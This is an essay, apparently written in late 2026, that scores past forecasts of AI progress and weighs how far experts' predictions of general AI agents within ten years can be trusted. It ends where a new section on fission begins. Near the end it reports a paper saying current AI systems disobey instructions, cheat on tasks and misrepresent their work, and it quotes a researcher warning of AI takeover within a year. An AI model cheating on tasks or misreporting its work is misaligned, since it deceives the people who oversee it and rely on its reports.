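In October 2016, the US government's National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report defined general AI as a system at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It stated that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades" and described this as the consensus of private-sector experts. A month earlier, the panel behind Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) had written that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", or was likely to in the near future.

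The council's forecast hasn't failed yet, unless one accepts the claims that AGI is already here. "At least decades" must mean at least two decades, which runs to late 2036, and only one has passed. The ten-year claim is almost the exact opposite of the council's forecast, since general agents that met the council's definition before then would prove the council wrong.

The AI100 panel's forecast is harder to judge. Agents now pursue a single goal for days. In September 2026, OpenAI set an internal system to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and roughly 10,000 agents worked on it together for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. But OpenAI's researchers chose the goal and launched the agents, so a defender of the panel can say that the goals weren't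 self-sustaining and that the forecast was therefore not wrong. It would still have been a poor guide for someone who wanted to know in 2016 whether machines would be doing days of goal-directed work within ten years. The panel's cautious forecast was vague, which makes it as hard to refute as Goertzel's optimistic one.

### The 2022 tournament

A forecast is much easier to score if it comes with a probability and a deadline. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, collected thousands of such forecasts. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear war. They worked in teams, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive reasoning. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025.

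Four of these concerned AI test results. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The fourth was whether AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what then happened:

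| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Progress beat the forecasters' expectations on all four questions, which counts against them. The 21.4% forecast alone would not, since events given that probability should happen about a fifth of the time. Some forecasters suspected that progress would exceed their expectations. One team wrote that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI", according to Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute. ChatGPT was released a month after the forecasting closed.

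The domain experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The climate results may explain why the experts' advantage on AI didn't carry over, since both groups expected green technology to improve faster than it did, and the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes a year, the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, and the result was 0.01 million. Experts may simply expect more change in their own field than superforecasters do, which would have made their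 forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

Pooling forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing the right group of forecasters. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. For comparison, educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The pooled forecasts may have beaten the first rule but didn't beat the second. Predicting no change would have been very inaccurate for AI scores in these years, but the institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suits such rules.

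An earlier set of forecasts had also been too low. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned forecasts of AI performance on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and the actual results fell far into the upper tail of the forecasters' predictions. He then registered his own forecasts and scored everyone's in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the best calibrated. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, while the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

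### Forecasts made since late 2024

The next round of forecasts went better. In one survey, participants predicted how well AI would do on several tests by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Test | Score at time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
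| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics with checkable answers) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Some participants may have benefited from seeing OpenAI's o3 model raise the FrontierMath score to 24% around that time. Even so, the forecast of a rise from 24% to 40% in a year was good.

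LEAP's panellists did worse, although they started later. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He joined the LEAP panel that August and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, yet AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and, by his account, 94% by September 2026.

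Epoch AI's 40.7% confirms the first of those results. Todd's figure for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, is less certain. The median LEAP expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025, while Todd says that AI had reached 53% by the end of that month. The relevant set has only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved and 53% would mean eight. The forecast for 2026 was too low on either figure, but the jump may be smaller than it looks. According to a reader's comment below the institute's post, the four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved only one problem, but not all the same one, and between them they had solved three of the five that GPT-5.2 solved.

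Todd also reports that most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. He forecast six hours by December and thinks this is on track. That makes another LEAP forecast look doubtful, in which the median expert gave even odds that the 80% horizon will reach eight hours by 2030. If going from three hours to eight, about one and a half doublings, took until the end of 2030, the horizon would double only about once every three years, whereas Todd's forecast implies one doubling in eight months.

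Forecasters also made errors about revenue and workplace use. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. The error was much smaller for workplace use, where most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 and the actual figure was 5.7%.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He says that anyone who expected what leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 would have done pretty well. This rule is generous, because something that takes 18 months instead of six is very late, and leaders' loose public statements are harder to score than LEAP's numerical forecasts. Todd also has some interest in the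 conclusion, because he published an argument for short timelines that people criticised as hype. The evidence against the LEAP forecasts doesn't depend on his judgement, though, because anyone can compare the published forecasts with the scores. His "almost everyone" is too strong, because the participants in Epoch AI's comparison did well.

He gives a plausible explanation for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would stay fast or return to the older trend. Many of his forecasts were about halfway between the two trends, and the faster one continued.

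### Have machines really solved the famous mathematics problems?

The largest error Todd reports is in mathematics. In ESPAI's December 2024 round, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a long-standing problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced that an internal system had solved one of these problems by showing that the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down in finite time.

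Independent mathematicians have checked only part of this. OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Lean is very good at catching faulty steps, but people still have to check that it proves the right statement. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but found it hard to learn anything from. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean version doesn't match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen nevertheless thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Todd notes that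 formal validation could take several years.

OpenAI's second claim covers half of another Millennium problem. On 26 October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic forces, is mathematically sound. A committee of five outside physicists chosen by OpenAI said on 10 November that it was satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists checked that the Lean version of the proof states the right problem, and they published its million or so lines of code. OpenAI hasn't released the 1,147-page written proof, which the physicists said they "do not claim to fully understand". The other half, known as the mass gap, is still open.

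The Navier–Stokes result is probably correct but not fully verified. If it is correct, the median researcher's forecast was 28 years too late for a result that was only about two years away. Some mathematicians would have been less surprised. Martin Hairer, who works on such equations, told NPR that everyone had agreed Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. The Yang–Mills proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s.

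Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", meaning hard work along a known path, from insight. People can forecast grind reasonably well but can hardly forecast insight at all. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis. If mathematicians accept the proof of it that Alpöge announced in November, it will be harder to say that AI has only sped up work that was already under way.

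### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and build superintelligence. Todd cites a grading on the authors' own blog, which found that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event the scenario places two years after publication would happen after 27 to 34 months. The scenario follows the course of events its authors thought most likely, but their median dates were later, so they should have expected some delay. The scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

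A lag of a few months over a year and a half is a good result for such an aggressive scenario, and Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. But its accuracy so far is only modest evidence for its most dramatic predictions, which come later, when AI systems take over research and progress speeds up sharply.

Predictions of large economic effects have done worse. Altman suggested in January 2025 that agents might make a real difference to companies' output that year. Todd says he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Many of the people who underestimated AI's test scores therefore judged its effect on the economy correctly. If high scores quickly led to finished work, they would probably have been wrong about both. Of his own forecasts, Todd thinks the one for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026,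 $225 billion, may turn out too high.

Physical tasks are another exception. Between about 2017 and 2022, companies made very optimistic forecasts about driverless cars, and some, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, have since abandoned the business. This is more relevant to HLMI than to general agents, but it is a recent case of the AI industry being too optimistic for years.

### From test scores to working agents

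It is tempting to argue that since experts have underestimated AI on tests, they are probably also underestimating how soon general agents will arrive. How good this argument is depends partly on how many separate errors there were. Take the four XPT results and treat each group's average as one forecaster's probability. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probability of all of them would be

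0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about 1 in 32,000. The same sum for the domain experts gives about 1 in 500, so the experts' forecasts would fit the results some 65 times better.

But the outcomes weren't independent, because the same advances in language models raised all the scores. If, at the other extreme, an Olympiad gold guaranteed the other three outcomes, the probability of all four would equal the probability of the gold, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The experts' forecasts would then fit less than four times better. The actual link between the outcomes was somewhere between these extremes. LEAP's questions add more cases, but many concern the same models and the same two skills, mathematics and programming.

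Errors in percentage points also exaggerate how far off the timing was. Scores on a test usually rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near 100%. The pace is easier to see in the odds, the ratio of problems solved to problems missed. On FrontierMath, the odds doubled about five times in 2025, as the score rose from 2% to 40.7%, and another four and a half times by September 2026, when it reached 94%. In both periods, they doubled every two to two and a half months. Someone who had the pace exactly right but the timing wrong by five months would have forecast about 15% or 73% for the end of 2025. Either would look like a large miss, though five months hardly matters to a claim about ten years. Some forecasts were far off in time as well. AI came close to Todd's forecast for 2030 more than three years early.

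A more serious problem is that benchmarks differ from real jobs. Test problems come with clear instructions and an answer that a computer can check, and developers can train models on similar problems. In 2025 many people in the industry hoped that models trained this way would also improve at messier work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that they mostly didn't, though they became much better at mathematics, logic and programming. The failure of models to design useful evaluations for METR supports this.

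However, this objection has been wrong before. Todd expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be small. Evidence of agents' persistence is also growing outside benchmarks. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter generally sceptical of fast timelines, accepts that agents can now work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck or confused. Mathematics is still unusual in how completely a computer can check the result. The forecasting errors are therefore good evidence that experts' predicted dates for checkable work tend to be too late, but much weaker evidence about work that only a person can judge.

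Readers also can't simply adopt the long-run views of the forecasters who have been most accurate so far. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved XPT questions and their estimates of existential risk by 2100. That finding concerns risk rather than AGI dates, but it is a reason not to assume that skill at short-run forecasting carries over to long-run forecasting.

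In one XPT question much closer to the subject, participants forecast whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, although Hadshar shows that only five domain experts answered and that all the experts together gave it 3%. If Bostrom does affirm it, the domain experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the two groups' forecasts will have been almost equally accurate, since the superforecasters gave that outcome 99% and the domain experts 91%.

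## How far should a prominent researcher's word be trusted?

Most people hear the ten-year claim from a few famous experts, who disagree with each other. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two options for a layperson. She can try to settle the question herself, which is extremely unpromising when the experts have years of training that she lacks, or she can judge how reliable the experts are. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman took the second approach and listed five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including degrees and prizes), their interests and biases, and their past record.

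Arguments are of limited help to non-specialists, who cannot check most of the premises. Goldman suggests watching how experts respond to each other instead. If Smith answers every objection from Jones, but Jones doesn't answer Smith's, Smith probably knows more. This is weak evidence, because a practised debater can give the same impression without knowing more.

Prizes are also a limited guide to whose forecasts to trust. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now think human-level AI may be close, but LeCun thinks current methods won't lead there. The award is good evidence that all three understand how neural networks learn, but not that any of them can predict when AGI will arrive. Goldman distinguishes experts in the strong sense, who hold many true beliefs about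 a field's main questions and can work out answers to new ones, from experts in the weak sense, who only have to know the evidence and what colleagues make of it. The three prizewinners are experts on AGI timing in the weak sense, but nobody has yet shown that they are experts in the strong sense.

Counting the experts on each side is tempting, but Goldman shows with a little probability theory when it fails. Suppose an expert, X, believes a hypothesis H. The strength of X's belief as evidence is the probability that X would believe H if it were true, divided by the probability that X would believe it if it were false. If a second expert, Y, agrees, that ratio grows by a factor of

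P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

If another researcher, Y, is as likely to follow a prominent researcher, X, when X is wrong as when X is right, Y's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence, however reliable X is. Goldman's extreme case is a guru with devoted followers, but the same is true if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong.

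For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of general agents within ten years, and an expert is twice as likely to predict them if they are coming as if they aren't. The expert's prediction raises the 30% to 46%. A second expert who is equally good and fully independent raises it to 63%, while one who only repeats the first expert's view leaves it at 46%. AI researchers are usually between these two cases, because they read the same papers and watch the same test results. Goldman remarks that even people who never influence each other directly often take their views from a common third party.

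Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be the best evidence a layperson has. She can use it even if she can't assess the expert's current claims, because claims can become easier to check over time. For example, only an astronomer can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day can see whether it happens.

### Regular environments and prompt feedback

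The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while his colleague in the field Gary Klein had studied how people such as firefighters make good decisions in a hurry. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had long practice in it with prompt, clear feedback. Experienced firefighters and intensive-care nurses often meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't, though they may feel just as sure of themselves.

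An AI researcher predicting how the next model will perform is more like the firefighter. She constantly trains models, guesses how each will do, and finds out within days or weeks. Part of her environment is also unusually regular, because scaling laws link a model's prediction error to its size, data and training computation. Her intuition about the next six months therefore deserves some trust. But she gets almost no such feedback on ten-year forecasts. A researcher who started making them at 40 would see only about three fall due before she was 70.

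Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than a novice's, or even than chance, and that experts are prone to much the same biases as everyone else. The point about biases is fair, but the rest seems too strong for AI, since domain experts did clearly better than superforecasters on AI questions in the 2022 tournament.

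### What insiders know and what they infer

Goldman compares experts to eyewitnesses. A juror who didn't see a crime can still ask whether a witness was there and has good eyesight. Staff at AI companies have likewise seen much that outsiders haven't, including which methods have failed, how unreleased models score, and how much of their own work they hand over to agents.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, drew partly on firsthand knowledge in an interview earlier in 2026. R&D World reports that he described a model whose first stage of training OpenAI had just finished, and said it contained about two years' worth of research. He also said that an engineer couldn't get one version of the company's AI to do low-level systems programming, but that the next version did the job from a design document, then tested and improved its own work. Brockman might exaggerate, but he was in a position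 to know about these events.

In the same interview he said that he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI and that it was extremely clear it would arrive within the next couple of years. He was inferring this from what he had seen, and someone with the same facts could reach a different conclusion. It is also unclear what the 70 to 80% measures. By September he thought OpenAI had reached AGI.

Insiders' predicted dates still have some value because they draw on inside knowledge. Researchers who had just seen a disappointing training run, for example, would probably talk less boldly. But outsiders can rarely check what insiders know. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that much of the data on how far AI is automating AI research exists only inside the companies, which publish some of it voluntarily and unevenly.

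### Individual forecasts, scored

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website that tracks prominent predictions about AI. By September it had settled five of them and graded four as misses. It deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so a 20% success rate can't stand for researchers in general, and most of its misses came from optimists. Sceptics have missed too:

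| Who and when | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas Hofstadter, 1979 | No program that only plays chess will beat everyone | Wrong: Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years, so people should stop training them | Wrong |
| Elon Musk, 2020 | AI vastly smarter than people in less than five years | Wrong |
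| Paul Christiano, 2021 | 8% chance that AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | It did, in July 2025 |
| Yann LeCun, 2022 | However large, a model trained only on text won't learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong: chatbots could answer such questions by 2023 |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | Agents may join the workforce in 2025 and change what companies produce | Mostly wrong for 2025 |
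| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code within three to six months | Wrong on the date |
| Gary Marcus, before August 2025 | GPT-5 will be underwhelming | Broadly right about its reception |

The Ledger grades Hinton's forecast by the number of radiologists in the United States, which rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. This is a better test of his advice to stop training radiologists than of his forecast, which was about what deep learning could do rather than how many people hospitals would employ. The forecast still failed, since no system in 2021 could interpret the full range of scans that radiologists do. The advice was worse, because there is now a shortage of radiologists.

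Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was right about the direction but too early. Chan and colleagues cite his company's own figures, in which AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. So even a company that builds coding agents had reached only "over 80%" 14 months after he spoke. Altman was also too early rather than simply wrong, because coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity" by April 2026, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Such delays matter little to a ten-year claim. Musk's errors are harder to excuse as bad timing, because he set a far more demanding target and has kept moving the date.

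The Olympiad row shows the limits of grading forecasts as hits and misses. Christiano gave his 8% in a disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the Ledger credits Yudkowsky with a hit. But Yudkowsky had only put the chance at over 16%, so both men thought an AI gold medal unlikely. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by roughly two to one, which is some evidence of foresight but much less than "hit" suggests.

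The company heads named dates that were too early, whereas the sceptics Hofstadter and LeCun wrongly said that a certain kind of program would never do a certain task. Each had picked a task that seemed to need real understanding, but a program did it anyway, either without that understanding or with more of it than he expected.

### Who gains from being believed

Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This gap could arise without anyone lying, because companies may choose which drugs to test, which comparisons to make, and which results to publish.

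Leaders of AI companies have an obvious interest in predicting short timelines, but that doesn't make their predictions false, and their recent forecasting record should count for more than suspicion about their motives. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* called them "outrageously motivated", since they compete for investment, and asked why anyone trusts them more than cryptocurrency executives on the future of cryptocurrency. Goldman's ratio shows how much such a motive could weaken a prediction. If a company head had a 90% chance of predicting imminent AGI when it is imminent and an 80% chance when it isn't, his prediction would multiply the odds by only about 1.1. But Todd found that company leaders' recent forecasts were only slightly too fast, while those of most people without their interests were too slow.

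The critics have interests of their own. LeCun left Meta and founded a company to pursue a different approach, which will look more valuable if the current one stalls. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who sold an AI company to Uber, says a paper he wrote in 2022 got him "excommunicated" from the field. He has argued for decades that neural networks alone won't be enough, so it would be painful for him to be wrong now. R&D World reports that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has praised Marcus for seeing the limits of language models. The praise surprised people because Sutton is famous for arguing that general methods with more computation always win. But Sutton has spent his career on systems that learn from experience rather than from text, so his doubts about language models also favour his own approach. Researchers who work on AI risk, meanwhile, gain attention and funding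 when AGI seems close.

Goldman worries most about biases that a whole field shares, because then the layperson can't find an unbiased expert to compare with the others. He suggests that researchers seeking funding might habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders. This concern fits AI reasonably well, though researchers with rival approaches compete for the same money and criticise each other harshly, which helps the layperson spot exaggeration.

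### Calls to slow down

American courts usually exclude second-hand statements, but they make an exception for some that would have damaged the speaker, on the theory that people seldom harm themselves with a lie or, in Goldman's terms, that few people would make such a statement if it were false. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company head would call for slower AI development if dangerously capable AI were close, and a 5% chance if it weren't. His call would multiply the odds that such AI is close by four.

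In September 2026, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking for coordination on the speed of AI development. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with him and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Amodei has since written a second part. In *AI #197*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the second part sets out what AI legislation should include and what Anthropic has already done on its own.

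The calls may serve these companies' interests, even though they look like statements against interest because slower development would reduce sales. Calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises it, and Zvi notes in *AI #195* that Anthropic listed on the stock market in November. Rules that apply to everyone also tend to keep the leading company ahead. Chan and colleagues favour such rules but warn that badly designed ones could let a government slow every company except one it favours. If these benefits would lead a company head to call for a slowdown 15% of the time even when nothing dangerous was close, his call multiplies the odds by 1.3 instead of four.

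Actions that require sacrifice are more persuasive than essays. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, though Zvi describes OpenAI's version only as "at least some form" of this. OpenAI also gave up potential revenue from GPT-6.1 Astra when it abandoned the rollout. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone, has pledged to donate his equity. He is clearly sincere, but sincere people can be wrong, and all of these actions are weak evidence of when general agents might arrive. A company might shelve a model, for example, simply because it doesn't reliably follow instructions.

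### Changes of mind

People take notice when an expert gives up a position she has defended in public, because she usually has something to lose by doing so. Hinton left Google in May 2023 and said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". His reasons were that chatbots could do things he hadn't expected, such as explaining why a joke is funny, and that digital systems might learn better than brains because many copies of a model can share what each one learns. Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that July that he, too, had shortened his estimate, from decades or even centuries to between a few years and a few decades.

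Both men were reacting to the same few chatbots, and they know each other well, so their changes of mind count as less than two independent pieces of evidence. Hinton's forecast runs from 2028 to 2043, so it is too early to judge. He has erred in both directions before. In 2016 he expected too much too soon from AI in radiology, and by 2023 he thought he had been expecting too little from AI in general.

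Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, has publicly changed his forecast more often than anyone else of comparable prominence. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his median dates for AGI as 2027 in January 2025, 2028 in February and the end of 2029 in August. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that by the beginning of 2026 he was saying "around 2030". These changes ran against his interest, because each made the title of his best-known work look less accurate.

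In April 2026 he reversed direction, moving his median for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and his colleagues gave four reasons, mostly new measurements of time horizons, but one was his personal impression of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model impressed him so much that he cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. That cut is about 1.6 doublings, so at his estimate of four months per doubling, on a simple exponential trend, his impression of a single model brought the date forward by about six months.

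On 10 November the project published a bigger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Eli Lifland's previous median was around 2030. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which would certainly include general agents, will exist before 2028.

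Their main reason is METR's report on Anthropic, which estimated that progress there had roughly doubled in speed and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues turn this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI (2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Either their model was badly wrong over a very short period or METR's estimate is too high. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at 1.3 the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI of only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues blame their model and list several possible faults in it without settling on one. Their article also presents half a dozen ways of extrapolating to a date, most pointing to 2027 or the first half of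 2028. But these mostly start from the same recent acceleration, so their agreement adds little evidence.

Other people also changed their minds that month. On 19 November, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported for Defense One that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as early as next year, because AI is speeding up research and could create a runaway loop. Christiano, who had argued for years that AI progress would be fairly gradual, said that very rapid progress was coming very soon and that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. He wants development paused. According to Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, METR's report prompted many of these reassessments. In Goldman's terms, someone who has already taken the report into account should adjust only slightly more for each expert alarmed by reading it.

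Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also complains that they waited for three people from METR to confirm the acceleration instead of changing their minds months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their own. That seems unfair, because it is sensible to wait for an outsider to check an interested company's claims about itself, even though METR had to rely on Anthropic's data.

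### Twenty-two names on one paper

In September 2026, Chan and 21 colleagues published their paper on intelligence explosions. The colleagues include Hinton, Bengio, Andrew Barto (who founded modern reinforcement learning with Sutton), Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The Brazilian magazine Exame's headline was that the pace of AI could become uncontrollable in the coming years. The researchers do warn of this, but more guardedly. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They write that productivity gains from automating AI research "have not yet reached the threshold" for one, though newer systems are probably getting close.

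Their case depends heavily on a number called *r*, the returns to research effort. Suppose that AI systems do all AI research, and that doubling the quality of the software doubles the effective number of researchers. If *r* is above 1, the enlarged workforce finds the next doubling faster than the last one, and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, good ideas become harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows. In symbols, with *A* for software quality, *E* for research effort, λ for how much extra effort helps and β for how quickly ideas get harder to find,

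d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ, and *r* = λ/β

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. Chan and colleagues average the underlying figures to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

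However, the estimates are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval for *r* extends below 1, in one case to 0.38. If *r* were 0.9, with β unchanged, each doubling would take 7% longer than the last, and the same nine doublings would take about four and a half years. The authors also explain that the estimates of *r* may be too high because they come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so researchers may have credited software with progress that came from hardware. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements developers make after a model's initial training, which could make the estimates too low. Computing power might also be a bottleneck. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, software improvements alone can't produce an explosion, and the authors say nobody has enough data to settle whether experiments do have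 to grow this way.

The only date in the paper that looks like a forecast is mid-2028, by which "some tentative extrapolations" suggest AI will automate months-long AI research projects. A note attributes this to METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every three months since 2024. That is faster than the forecast requires. Going from tasks that take a working week, in November 2026, to tasks that take three months requires 3.7 doublings in about 19 months, or one every five months. As with other test results, the doubtful step is inferring performance on real research projects from performance on METR's tasks.

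The 22 signatures are much weaker evidence than 22 separate opinions would be, because the signatories agreed on one text and people who think the whole idea is nonsense wouldn't have signed it. The most informative signatures are probably those of Pachocki and Clark, because the text is unflattering to their companies. It says that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete. But much of the text's evidence that automation is advancing quickly comes from those companies' reports about themselves.

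The paper also concerns AI research rather than intellectual work in general. It predicts that AI research will be among the first kinds of work to be automated, since nearly all of it happens on computers and it has many clear measures of success. It also says that AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman in general. Someone could therefore sign the paper and still doubt that general agents will exist within ten years, but they would have to expect the feedback loop to stall or to stay confined to a few fields.

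## How can one tell whether the principles for building general agents are known?

The ten-year claim assumes that the principles are already known, and experts disagree about this too much for a layperson to take it on trust. Another way to check the assumption is to look at earlier technologies. Before people built the atomic bomb, or tried to build intelligent computers and laser defences, some of them wrote down what they knew and what was missing, and anyone can now compare their reasoning with what happened.

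### Fission, from 1933 to 1940

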